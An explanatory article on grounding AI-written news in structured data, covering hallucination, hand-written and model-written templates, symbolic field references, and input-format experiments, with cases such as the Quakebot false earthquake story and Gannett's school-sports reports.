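# Grounding AI-written news in structured data and templates, and its limits for causes and forecasts

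## What it means for a news sentence to be supported by data

In automated journalism, software produces news, most often from tables of figures such as company results, match scores and weather readings. For decades the software mainly inserted data into prewritten phrases. Newsrooms now also use large language models, which compose the sentences and sometimes add information that is not in the data. Grounding refers to methods that tie a model's text to a given source and discourage or block claims the source does not support. In financial and sports news, that source is often a record, which is a set of named fields with values that the newsroom treats as verified.

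### Why fluent text can lack support

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to assign probabilities to what might come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely word or piece of a word and adding it to the text so far. This procedure doesn't look up facts. The model can produce a well-formed sentence about a company's quarterly results because its training text contained many such sentences, and the sentence would be just as well formed if every figure in it were wrong.

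Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the problem affects any system fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not it writes word by word. They show that producing valid statements is in a sense harder than sorting valid statements from plausible false ones, and that the error rate in generated text is roughly at least twice the error rate in sorting. Sorting fails where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, we should expect a model with only that training to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Revenue for a quarter that ended last week is an even worse case, because it cannot be in the training text.

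Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a blank or a wrong answer, so guessing doesn't lower a model's score. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

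Data-to-text generation gives a system the facts it would otherwise lack along with the request. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) defines it as the conversion of tables, graphs or slot-value pairs into readable text. It differs from translation and summarisation because its input is not text. A system given the data may still depart from them. For *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020), Thomson and Reiter paid three annotators to check 21 basketball stories that neural systems of the time had written from game statistics. The annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story, including 184 wrong numbers. Those systems are long out of date, but their mistakes are still good test cases.

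### Faithful and true

Such a mistake is usually called a hallucination, though researchers have never fully agreed on what the term covers. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a correct one. Much recent work uses it to mean a false statement about the world. Liu and colleagues count only claims that are false according to a chosen reference, and they label claims that nobody can evaluate "unknown".

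The summarisation sense of hallucination is more useful for news written from a record, because an unsupported sentence is a problem for an editor before anyone knows whether it is true. In this sense, a hallucination is a statement in the output that the source contradicts or does not support. Liu and colleagues give an example of contradiction from earnings news, in which a company misses a revenue forecast of $2.3 billion in the source article but exceeds expectations in the summary. Unsupported additions are harder to spot, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, notes that they can often be accurate, drawn from knowledge outside the source.

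Text is faithful if the given source supports it, whether or not the source is right, so a sentence can be true but unfaithful. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a passage dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the passage.

A news sentence can also be faithful to its data and still be false. On 21 June 2017, the US Geological Survey (USGS) revised the location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had struck Santa Barbara in 1925. According to the USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, its notification software changed the year to 2025 and sent the revision to subscribers as an alert. The Los Angeles Times used a program called Quakebot to write stories from these alerts, and the paper sent one out about this earthquake. It soon retracted the story, explaining that the alert was incorrect, as CBS News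 reported in *USGS Embarrassed By Fake Quake Report*. The story's magnitude and location matched the alert, but no such earthquake had happened that afternoon. By LAist's account, the story said the earthquake had just struck, whereas the alert dated it eight years in the future, so the story's timing did not come from the alert.

Less dramatic cases of the same fault are more typical. In White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, an editor at the Associated Press, the American news agency, said that almost all errors in its automated company reports now came from wrong numbers entered at the start. Comparing the text with the record cannot catch these errors.

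Thomson and Reiter considered judging their basketball stories against the input data but decided against it. One system had no information about the next fixture and still wrote that the Phoenix Suns would play away to the Boston Celtics. Thomson and Reiter would not count this as an error if it were true, because they think readers care about what happened, not what was in the data. They also consider a Memphis Grizzlies game that is listed in the data as "home" without a city. Writing that the game was "in Memphis" is very probably right, but it would always count as an error in a strict comparison with the data.

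Their preference makes sense for grading finished stories, because the game is over and graders can look up the results. Software that is about to publish a story has only the record, which can't be used to distinguish a correct guess about the Celtics from a wrong one. An editor who wants to block the wrong guesses therefore has to block the correct ones too.

### Five sentences about one company

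Harlow Foods is an invented company. Its record for the third quarter gives revenue of $412 million, revenue of $380 million a year earlier, an average analysts' forecast of $405 million, and a share price down 6% on the day. A report on Harlow might contain any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Kind | Relation to the record |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $412 million. | Copied | Restates one field |
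| Revenue rose 8.4%. | Derived | (412 − 380) ÷ 380 = 0.0842 |
| Harlow had a strong quarter. | Characterisation | Adds a judgement; no field or rule defines "strong" |
| Shares fell because investors wanted faster growth. | Causal claim | Needs investors' reasons, which no field holds |
| Growth will slow. | Forecast | Needs later quarters, which no field holds |

A record supports a sentence if the sentence follows from the record by stated operations, such as copying a field, doing arithmetic, comparing values, rounding to a declared precision, or applying a written rule. By this test, the record supports the revenue figure and the growth rate, but not the claims about the strong quarter, the investors' motive, or the slowdown, even if all three are true.

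*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a looser test. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*". The test allows sums, so a writer given running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films may state a total of 558. It leaves the quality of the source to a separate judgement, so a statement can be faithful to its source and still be false. Because hearers differ in what they accept, Rashkin and colleagues asked five annotators to judge each example. If the writer names the operation used, such as addition, an editor or a program can repeat it and get the same answer.

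The operation also has to be the right one. In July 2015, as Business Insider's *Humans* recounts, the Associated Press reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year. They had actually about doubled in value. Netflix had just split its stock, turning each share into seven, and a share that doubles and then splits seven ways trades at two sevenths of its old price, which is 71% lower. The arithmetic was correct, but the two prices weren't comparable without adjusting for the split, so a stated operation for share-price changes would have to include that adjustment. An executive at the agency told Fusion, for *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?*, that the source of the error was not yet known, so it was unclear at the time whether the fault lay in the software or in the data it received.

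Characterisations can move into the derived class if someone defines them. Kukich's *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator* describes Ana, an early program that wrote stock market summaries from Dow Jones data. Ana's rules explicitly defined a "mixed" market as one in which the Dow average closed up but more stocks fell than rose. Harlow's newsroom could likewise define "strong" as growth above 5% and revenue above the forecast, and the sentence would then pass. But readers would not know the rule, and some would wonder how the quarter could be strong when the shares fell 6%. The basketball term "double-double" already has an exact numerical definition, yet Thomson and Reiter found that their systems almost always misapplied it.

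No such definition lets the data support the causal sentence. What investors wanted is a fact about people's minds, and Thomson and Reiter class the nearest basketball equivalent, claims about what players were worried about, as impossible to check. Kukich made a similar distinction. Ana could write that Eastman Kodak had advanced 2¾ to 85¾, but not that the company had announced a new colour film, because the announcement was an event outside the price data. Even with the announcement in the record, it would take a further step to get from "Kodak announced a film and its shares rose" to "its shares rose because of the film".

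The data doesn't support the forecast because it covers only two past quarters. But if Harlow's record had a field for the company's own prediction, "Harlow expects slower growth" would be a copied sentence about what Harlow expects.

### Hard cases

The data supports "Harlow beat expectations" if the sentence means that revenue, at 412, was higher than the analysts' average forecast of 405. But the sentence doesn't say whose expectations Harlow beat, or on what measure. Investors may have hoped for more than the analysts did, and Harlow's profit, which its record does not include, may have disappointed everybody. In the Associated Press's *Netflix*, an automated story about one fourth quarter, profit of $2.11 a share missed an average estimate of $2.20, while revenue of $8.83 billion beat a forecast of $8.72 billion. The story gives each comparison separately and names the survey of 13 analysts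 behind it, which makes both sentences easy to verify.

Harlow's figures support "about 8%" but not, by any ordinary convention, "nearly 10%." If the record's revenue figures are rounded to the nearest million, the true growth rate lies somewhere between 8.1% and 8.7%, so "8.42%" would be too precise. Rounding before comparing figures can also cause errors. If revenue had been $405.4 million and the forecast $404.6 million, software that rounded both to the nearest million first would wrongly report a tie.

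"Shares fell after the results" is the hardest of these to judge because it literally states only an order of events. Harlow's record does not quite establish even that order. It gives the day's fall but no publication time, and if Harlow released its results after the market closed, the fall came first. If time stamps for both events showed that the fall came later, the data would support the literal claim. Readers would probably still take it as an explanation, just as "she ate the oysters and fell ill" implies in ordinary speech that the oysters made her ill.

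A phrase can convey a cause without stating one. In experiments reported in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, Gershman and Ullman (2023) found that people who read that X is "associated with an increased risk of" Y took it to mean that X causes Y. People who read only that X is "associated with" Y inferred instead that Y causes X. The studies tested "associated" and not "after", so how strongly the effect carries over to market reports is an open question.

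For example, one run of the Ana program described the market as "sliding downhill" late in the day, while another run on the same prices described it as "pushed downhill". "Pushed" implies that something caused the fall, and the Dow Jones data contained no possible cause.

A test that looked only at literal content would accept all this. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to fail any output that misrepresents its source through misleading wording or missing context. The support test needs the same provision, so that what a reader will understand from the sentence must follow from the record. For Harlow, the record supports little more than "Shares fell 6% on the day", placed well away from the revenue figures.

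### Where automated news began

Automated news developed in subjects where copied and derived sentences can make up much of a report. Ana's sample reports covered trading on 12 January 1983, using half-hourly values of the Dow Jones average. Kukich named weather and quarterly economic reports as further candidates because they too come from regularly updated databases. Researchers did work on weather, and Thomson and Reiter cite work from 2005, co-written by Reiter, on choosing words in computer-generated forecasts. By 2014, the Associated Press had been turning data from a statistics company into the columns of sports results that newspapers print in small type for several years.

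Earnings stories followed that year. In *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories*, Colford reported that the agency planned to replace about 300 manually written company reports a quarter with up to 4,400 automatic ones of 150 to 300 words each. Zacks Investment Research would supply the figures and Automated Insights the software, using a story structure the agency had helped design. By early 2015, according to White, the agency was producing more than 3,000 automated stories a quarter, with far fewer errors than when staff wrote them by hand. Testing before launch had turned up "a fair number" of mistakes, which the three organisations fixed one by one.

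Companies listed on American stock exchanges mostly report the same few numbers every quarter, and analysts publish forecasts for many of these companies that can be compared with the results. The software therefore had good data to work from, and its sentences hardly varied. The agency did not use it to go beyond these figures. Colford wrote that the agency's journalists would concentrate on "what the numbers mean" and on what executives told analysts in calls on the day the results came out.

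## Templates and field references

The Associated Press's earnings stories hardly varied because the software worked from templates. A template is text written in advance, with slots that software fills from a record. People can write the template, a language model can write it once as ordinary code, or a model can write a new one for every article. In each case, software copies the values, so revenue of 412 in the record can't become 421 in the article.

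### Templates written by people

A template for Harlow Foods needs sentences with slots, and conditions for choosing between the sentences. Part of it might look like this, with each slot in curly braces:

| Condition | Sentence |
|---|---|
| `revenue` is above `last_year` | `Revenue rose {growth}% to ${revenue} million.` |
| `revenue` is below `last_year` | `Revenue fell {growth}% to ${revenue} million.` |
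| `revenue` equals `last_year` | `Revenue was unchanged at ${revenue} million.` |
| `revenue` is above `forecast` | `That beat the average analysts' forecast of ${forecast} million.` |
| `revenue` is below `forecast` | `That missed the average analysts' forecast of ${forecast} million.` |
| `share_change` is below zero | `Shares fell {share_change}% on the day.` |

The software calculates `growth` as 100 × (`revenue` − `last_year`) ÷ `last_year`, rounded to one decimal place. It drops any minus sign before filling a slot, to avoid phrases like "fell −8.4%". From Harlow's record it produces "Revenue rose 8.4% to $412 million. That beat the average analysts' forecast of $405 million." The sentence about the shares goes in its own paragraph at the end, away from the revenue figures.

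Even this small template has gaps. It has no sentence for revenue that exactly matches the forecast, and if revenue went from $380.0 million to $380.1 million, it would print "rose 0.0%". The growth formula would also fail if the newsroom reused it for the profit of a company that went from a $10 million loss to a $5 million profit. The formula gives (5 − (−10)) ÷ (−10), or −150%, and with the minus sign dropped, the story would say that profit "rose 150%". Somebody has to foresee each such case and write a rule for it.

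Journalists have often done this work themselves. Ken Schwencke, a reporter and programmer at the Los Angeles Times, started on Quakebot after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, according to Poynter (2014). He set the parameters that the program followed. Lede AI, a company that grew out of a small Ohio newsroom, automated stories about school sports. Its co-founder Jay Allred said in On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle* that the software sorts each game into a scenario, such as a close game, a blowout or a fourth-quarter comeback, and picks from a library of templates. He said that a person had written every word and comma in the library and that others had checked it. His newsroom had one full-time sports reporter and well over 20 high schools to cover, so the software wrote up games that no reporter attended.

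Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, acknowledge that careful templates can give strict guarantees against hallucination. They object that templates take a lot of manual work, suit only one subject and may sound robotic. The guarantee also depends on the fixed text that people write between the slots. If someone at Harlow's newspaper had written "Investors cheered as revenue rose {growth}%", the software would print that sentence every quarter, however investors had reacted.

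### Rules that a model writes once

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) used a language model to write the rules that people would otherwise write by hand. The rules are Python code, and once written, they produce every text without the model. An editor could read and correct them before any article was published.

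Each input fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Harlow Foods, third-quarter revenue, $412 million). The system needs examples that pair such facts with human-written text, from which it learns rules for phrasing them. Each rule covers a particular combination of relations. A fixed program then splits the input into groups of facts that match the rules, applies the rules and merges the results into one text.

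How the program groups facts can affect what the text conveys. A rule that covers both revenue and forecast can compare them and write "beat", but if separate rules handle them, readers get two figures and no comparison. Such a system also needs a default rule, such as "The {relation} of {subject} is {object}", for new relations. That rule could produce "The adj Q3 rev of Harlow Foods is $409 million", which is faithful to the data but too awkward to publish.

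Learning from examples carries another risk. If the human text for one company called it "the snack maker", a rule fitted too closely to that example could use the same phrase for a steel company.

Warczyński and colleagues tested their system on WebNLG, a public collection of facts paired with human-written text. Its output scored higher on two measures of quality than text the same large language model wrote directly. BLEU counts the word sequences that a text shares with human versions, and BLEURT is a trained model. The system also hallucinated less than BART, a smaller and older language model that they trained on the same data. But BART is a weak baseline, and a newsroom would care more about the comparison with the large model.

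Readability had its limits too. The system generated more than 113,000 rules for WebNLG, so an editor could read any one of them but never all. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, replaced them with 16 programs, one for each subject area, and a typical program ran to 168 lines. Their method needs no human-written examples. Several copies of a language model, each with its own instructions, build the program in a loop:

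1. A tester lists the relations in the data and writes sample inputs and outputs, 50 at a time, until at least three tests cover each relation.
2. An architect decides which functions the program needs, and an engineer writes them one by one.
3. Software runs the program on the tests, and a model judges, yes or no, whether each output correctly states its facts. The run stops after five failures.
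4. An analyst reads the design, the code and the failed tests, and either sends certain functions back to the engineer or asks the architect for a new design.

The loop ends when the program passes every test or reaches a limit of 10 rounds for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 for the other models. Six specialists then examined 100 outputs from each of three systems. In the table, minor hallucinations are slips such as a misspelt name, and major ones are facts that the data does not support.

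| System | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Clumsy or ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on the data | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3, writing directly | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Code written by GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Even if a check of 100 texts finds no hallucinations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. On the full WebNLG test set, a model acting as judge found unsupported additions in 2.9% of the code's outputs and 4.4% of Llama's. The code left out facts more often than Llama did, in 11.1% of outputs compared with 8.0%.

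The gap was much wider on a set of facts in which names had been switched so that the data contradicted common knowledge. On this set, the judge found additions in 20.9% of Llama's texts and 6.9% of the code's. A plausible reason is that Llama drew on what it had learned about the real people and places, which the code could not do. This matters for news because a surprising result is often the reason for a story. However, only 52% of the code's texts were judged grammatical, against 82% of Llama's. Some programs also failed on these additional tests because the dates were in an unfamiliar format.

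Code is also easy to repair. Lango and Dušek highlighted a word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers which line had produced it, which took them 9.6 seconds on average. The engineers also fixed every omission that the specialists had found, nearly always within five minutes. The finished programs generated text for the whole WebNLG test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while Llama took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor. In a newsroom, a faulty rule would spoil every article that used it until someone noticed, but correcting the rule would fix all later articles.

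### A new template for every article

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues still had the language model write each article, but with field names in place of values. They call this symbolically grounded generation, or SymGen. A record is *d* = {(*f*₁, *v*₁), …, (*f*ₙ, *v*ₙ)}, where each *f* is a field's name and each *v* its value. A model normally writes a sequence *y* of items from its vocabulary *V*. In SymGen it writes a sequence *ỹ* of items from *V* ∪ *F*, where *F* is the set of field names, so each item is either ordinary text or a field reference. A program called a parser then replaces each reference with the field's value.

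For Harlow, the model might write this:

`Harlow's revenue came to ${revenue} million, up from ${last_year} million a year earlier and ${revenue - forecast} million more than analysts had forecast.`

The parser turns it into "Harlow's revenue came to $412 million, up from $380 million a year earlier and $7 million more than analysts had forecast." (SymGen itself uses double braces, following a templating language called Jinja.) The parser also does the subtraction in the last slot, which gives the $7 million. On screen, a reader can point at a number and see which field it came from.

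The model can write in this notation from the start, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call direct SymGen. In the indirect version, it first writes an ordinary article and then rewrites it with references. This should preserve the quality of the prose, but the model has to generate about twice as much text. The indirect version was also unreliable with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so they used it only with the stronger GPT-4. Both models are now several generations old, and the results below date from that period.

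Three of the researchers checked whether the references in 20 basketball summaries pointed to the right fields, making 9,068 judgements in all. The references were right 99.77% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, a simple program searched the finished text for each value in the record and linked every match to that value's field. It was right only 35.40% and 46.10% of the time, respectively. The basketball records had 644 fields on average, so a 6 in the text might match one player's rebounds, another's assists and several other things. The models had the advantage of choosing the field as they wrote the sentence.

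They also asked 60 people to look for planted errors in basketball summaries. Each error was made by swapping one field reference for another whose value differed by no more than two. In an example from the practice round, a summary credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37, and pointing at the 38 revealed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. With the links to fields on screen, people took about 20% less time (1.98 minutes instead of 2.50) and felt somewhat more confident, but they were no better at finding the errors.

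SymGen made the prose worse on complicated records but not on simple ones. On short biographies of invented people, with about 19 fields each, GPT-4's BLEU score rose from 32.4 in ordinary writing to 36.8 with direct SymGen and 37.6 with indirect SymGen when the prompt included two examples. On basketball reports, with one example, it fell from 9.1 to 7.0 with direct SymGen and 8.3 with indirect. The parser also printed "undefined" for any reference it could not resolve, and if the notation was faulty, it replaced the whole article with "The text is not available."

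A smaller test used 32 questions about companies, such as how Netflix's book value compared with that of the chip equipment maker ASML. Without examples in the prompt, direct SymGen cut GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers from 93.75% to 65.63%, and GPT-4's from 93.75% to 87.5%. In some failures, GPT-3.5 referred to the right figures but picked the wrong one as the largest. Comparing numbers may have been harder for the model when it wrote only their names.

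SymGen does not stop a model from typing a number itself instead of naming a field. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank (Solatorio, 2025), shows which of these numbers have been verified. The model writes each number with an identifier for its entry in the data, and the display software compares the number with that entry. The software marks the number as verified if it matches under a stated policy, such as exact equality or rounding to one decimal place, and shows a warning if it does not. A number with no identifier stays unmarked. In Solatorio's demonstration, the data gave the Philippines' growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, the model wrote 5.69%, and the software issued a warning because the policy required an exact match. A policy for journalism could accept a number described as "about" right if it falls within a set tolerance.

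The proposal covers only values that appear in the data. Harlow's growth rate of 8.4% would be unmarked unless the record had a field for it. Solatorio says early experiments suggest models can learn to add the identifiers reasonably often, but reports no measured trial.

Inserted values can also make a sentence ungrammatical. If Harlow opened one shop, a template with a fixed plural would print "opened 1 shops", and such errors are far more common in languages with more word endings. *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) describes a solution for German medical notes. The model places the references, and the software that fills them also adds the endings, changing the name Fehling to Fehlings and the title Herr to Herrn where the sentence requires it. The software records the exact position of every value it inserts, so each one is easy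 to trace.

### What still gets through

None of this helps when the record is false. In the Los Angeles Times's 2017 earthquake case, the alert email had the wrong date in its subject line (Anchorage Daily News, 2017). Few news organisations acted on the alert, which *California earthquake alarm sounded* attributes to the date. A condition rejecting events dated in the future would have stopped Quakebot too. A spokesperson for the paper told iMediaEthics (2017) that an editor reviews every Quakebot post before publication and that the posts rely on the USGS alone. If an editor reviewed this one, they missed the date. The paper was still using Quakebot, with an editor's review, when SCEC (2025), a Californian earthquake research centre, described the program.

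A rule about dates would not catch a false record that looks normal. On December 4, 2025, the USGS's early warning system, ShakeAlert, sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. No such earthquake had occurred, according to the USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Nothing about the place, date or magnitude would have made a template reject the record.

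Withdrawing a false record doesn't always work either. In May 2015 the USGS emailed alerts for several earthquakes in northern California that had not happened. It soon deleted the false records, but a software fault kept the deletion notices from reaching subscribers. A program that relied on the emails would have kept treating the earthquakes as real.

Empty slots caused a more visible failure in August 2023, when newspapers owned by the American chain Gannett published dozens of Lede AI's reports on school games. A soccer report in the Columbus Dispatch began "The Worthington Christian WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT", with the slot name printed where the mascot belonged. The losing team's mascot was missing in the same way. Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023) reports that Gannett then paused the project and did not answer a question about whether its newsrooms had reviewed the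 reports before publication. The Dispatch's own principles required staff to verify AI-generated content before publishing it.

Allred blamed bugs in code that his company had written specially for Gannett. The same code produced some stories with two opening paragraphs that gave the same facts in slightly different words. So a slot can stay empty because of a bug as well as missing data. Either way, a final search for leftover slot names would have found the problem, and a backup sentence without mascots could have replaced the faulty one.

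Axios discussed the episode as part of newsrooms' experiments with generative AI, but On the Media called the service non-generative, and Allred's account of it supports that. A person wrote the phrase that readers mocked most, "close encounter of the athletic kind". Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Allred, found it or something similar in more than 140 of that year's articles on the website of Allred's newsroom. According to TheWrap's *Gannett Pauses Use of AI-Written Stories After Brutal Social Media Pushback*, the soccer report with the missing mascots also contained the line "The scoreboard was in hibernation". No field in a record of scores supports or contradicts a line like that. Readers also complained that the reports rarely named players. A template can name players only if the record includes them.

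Correct values can give a misleading picture of the news. The Associated Press' automated story *Netflix beats 2Q profit forecasts* reported second-quarter 2016 profit of 9 cents a share, against an average estimate of 2 cents, and revenue of $2.11 billion, in line with forecasts. It also said the shares were down 14% since January, using a price from the final minutes of trading that day. After the market closed, the shares fell as much as another 15%. Netflix had hoped to add 2.5 million subscribers but added 1.7 million, according to Digital Trends' *Netflix's latest bout of bad news sends stock plummeting*. That article also says revenue fell short of expectations, so the two stories may have used different forecasts.

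The automated headline reported Netflix's profit, which was not the main news for investors that evening. Ingram (2016), in *Here's Why Netflix's Share Price Is Getting Clobbered*, focused on a growth company's need to meet investors' hopes every quarter. Roush (2018), in *How automated earnings stories may miss the news*, quotes an article by Ben Ashwell of IR Magazine that names Netflix and the sportswear company Under Armour among the companies whose automated stories had correct figures but too little context. Ashwell identified mergers and non-standard profit measures as frequent sources of trouble. An editor can add a subscriber slot to the template once it is clear that subscribers matter, but next quarter's news may depend on something else.

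With SymGen, the words between the slots can also be wrong. A model could write that Harlow's revenue of `${revenue} million` fell short of the forecast of `${forecast} million`. Both references would be correct and the parser would fill in 412 and 405, but the sentence would be false. The hand-written template prevents this mistake by making "beat" and "missed" each depend on a condition. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that text around accurate references may still be wrong.

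Having people write the template sentences does not solve the problem if a model still chooses what fills the slots. In *Provenance Before Prose*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this setup, which they call a hybrid template, with two models from that year. The model read a set of statistical results and chose values for ready-made slots, and code then wrote the sentences. In a human check of clinical trial reports, 17 of the 119 that stated a clear direction (14.3%) had it backwards, for example by reporting a decrease as an increase. The rate was 12.0% when the models wrote freely. The difference is too small to show that the slots did harm, but they brought no improvement.

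The hybrid template also produced different reports from the same data. When Fan and colleagues ran it repeatedly on brain scan results, the numbers in the reports overlapped by only 61.1%. The choice of numbers affects what readers conclude. The analysis found 10,041 brain connections that differed between obese people and people of normal weight, but only 8 remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index, the measure that defined the groups. A template that prints only the first number leads readers to a wrong conclusion, even though it copies the number correctly.

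Their remedy is to settle each claim before the model writes anything. Code builds a list of permitted claims, and each entry fixes the source, the numbers, the direction and how strongly the text may state the claim. For Harlow, one entry would hold the figures 412 and 405, the direction "above" and permission for a plain statement. Code prints the numbers and the direction, and the model adds only connecting prose. With this method, the numbers overlapped by 98.5% between runs, and none of the 116 trial reports with a clear direction reversed it. Someone still has to define the kinds of claim and the warnings for each subject, much as a person writing a template by hand has to foresee each case. The connecting prose remained a weak point. Brain scan reports still contained an average of 0.75 strongly worded, unhedged sentences, down from 2.25 with the hybrid template.

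## Giving the model a structured record

A newsroom can also put the record in the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts writing, with an instruction such as "Write a 150-word report using only this data." The model then writes the whole report, including the numbers, without templates or field references. This is the loosest form of grounding, because no software copies the values into the text. However, the prose is more varied, and the newsroom doesn't have to foresee every case. It can still reduce errors by choosing how to set out the record.

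### One record in three formats

Harlow's third-quarter record could go into the prompt as ordinary prose:

> Harlow Foods posted third-quarter revenue of $412 million, against $380 million. The average forecast was $405 million. The stock lost 6% on the day.

It could also be a row in a table:

| company | quarter | revenue_usd_m | revenue_year_earlier_usd_m | revenue_forecast_usd_m | share_change_pct |
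|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Foods | Q3 | 412 | 380 | 405 | −6 |

Or it could be JSON, a notation that puts a name beside each value and lets one group of values sit inside another:

```
{
  "company": "Harlow Foods",
  "quarter": "Q3",
  "revenue_usd_million": {
    "actual": 412,
    "year_earlier": 380,
    "analysts_forecast": 405
  },
  "share_price": { "change_on_day_percent": -6 }
}
```

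With the prose version, the model has to infer that "against $380 million" refers to the same quarter a year earlier, and that analysts were forecasting revenue, not profit. A table's column headings make both clear. But the headings appear only once, so with several hundred rows the model has to match the fourth value in a row to a heading thousands of words back. JSON repeats the name beside every value, and its nesting groups the three revenue figures.

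None of the three contains Harlow's growth rate of 8.4%, so the model has to calculate it unless the newsroom adds a field. Totals are harder, as Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) found in *Moneyball with LLMs* when they had models read basketball commentary and fill in a table of each player's statistics. Told to reason step by step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 47% of the cells right and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 62%. The commentary lacks some of the necessary details, so a perfect score may be impossible. When the models only listed the individual events and a program added them up, the figures rose to 68% and 75%.

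Cricket commentary includes a summary of a batsman's innings when he is out. After Upadhyay and colleagues removed those summaries, GPT-4.1's accuracy on batsmen's figures fell from 89% to 61%. Much of its earlier accuracy had come from copying totals already in the commentary. A structured record with a field for each total likewise lets a news-writing model copy the figures instead of calculating them.

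### The basketball experiment

The most detailed comparison of formats comes from Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*. They picked 30 NBA basketball games from December 2024 and January 2025, sampling at random within four bands of winning margin, from very close games to wins by 20 points or more. Two openly available models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, wrote the reports. Both came out before that season began, so their training text could not include reports of these games.

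Each model wrote about each game three times, once from each format, for a total of 180 reports. The unstructured format was the original log from a statistics website, with entries such as "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". The row format split each play into 13 columns, including the time, the team, the players, the action, its outcome and the score. The JSON format nested much the same details under each play. The prompt required exactly 450 words on the most significant moments of each quarter, based strictly on the data.

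One of the researchers read all 180 reports and marked 3,312 errors. The table gives the average number of errors per 100 words and the length of the input in tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Input format | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | Input length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured log | 7.05 | 6.04 | about 13,000 tokens |
| Rows | 3.20 | 2.92 | about 28,000 tokens |
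| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 | 70,000 to 80,000 tokens |

JSON cut the error rate by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen compared with the log. The two models differed significantly only on the log, so the format made more difference than the choice of model. But Llama's reports averaged 408 words and Qwen's 505, so even with JSON a typical Llama report had about nine errors and a typical Qwen report about eleven. A newspaper would have to check them thoroughly before printing them.

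The errors fell into seven categories. These rates, again per 100 words, combine all three formats:

| Category | Example | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A tie "at 130-129" when the score was 123–123 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Name | LeBron James credited with a teammate's baskets | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Objective wording | "Layup" for a jump shot | 1.35 | 1.25 |
| Subjective wording | "Pivotal moment" | 0.31 | 0.61 |
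| Context | A player who was not in the league that season | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Not checkable | "Third straight victory" | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Other | Anything else | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Llama made more number errors partly because it used more numbers, about 8 to 12 per quarter compared with Qwen's 5 or 6. It also often calculated players' total points, though the prompt told the models not to, and it miscounted scoring runs. Both models sometimes replaced a lesser-known player with a star. For example, they credited James with baskets that Dalton Knecht had scored, probably because James appears far more often in training text.

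A second annotator checked nine of the reports. The two annotators agreed on 96% of number errors but only 31% of subjective wording, which play-by-play data can't confirm or refute. The totals for numbers are therefore much more reliable than those for phrases like "pivotal moment".

### Format or content

The log and the JSON differed in content as well as layout. The log gave players' initials and surnames, while the researchers' prepared versions gave full names. Working from one log, Qwen wrote Frank Ntilikina instead of Fred VanVleet and Christian Wood instead of Cam Whitmore. Each wrong player has the same first initial as the right one, and Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that the abbreviated names were one cause of such errors. The prepared versions also labelled the type of each action and each team's score, which a model reading the log had to extract from a description.

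The rows and the JSON held nearly the same details, so comparing them comes closer to testing format alone. Moving from rows to JSON reduced errors by 32% for Llama and 27% for Qwen. About four-fifths of the total improvement came from the step from log to rows, which changed both layout and content. A log with full names but no columns would have helped separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

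The same researchers had already shown that missing content causes errors. *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024) used ToTTo, a collection of Wikipedia tables in which only certain highlighted cells go to the model. One table covered a 1996 election to the US House of Representatives. Llama 2 received the name of the winner, Eleanor Holmes Norton, and her opponent's 7.54% share of the vote, but not Norton's 90%. It wrote that Norton had won with 7.54% and that her opponent had 22.38%, a figure found nowhere in the table. After the researchers added the missing cells, it gave both shares correctly.

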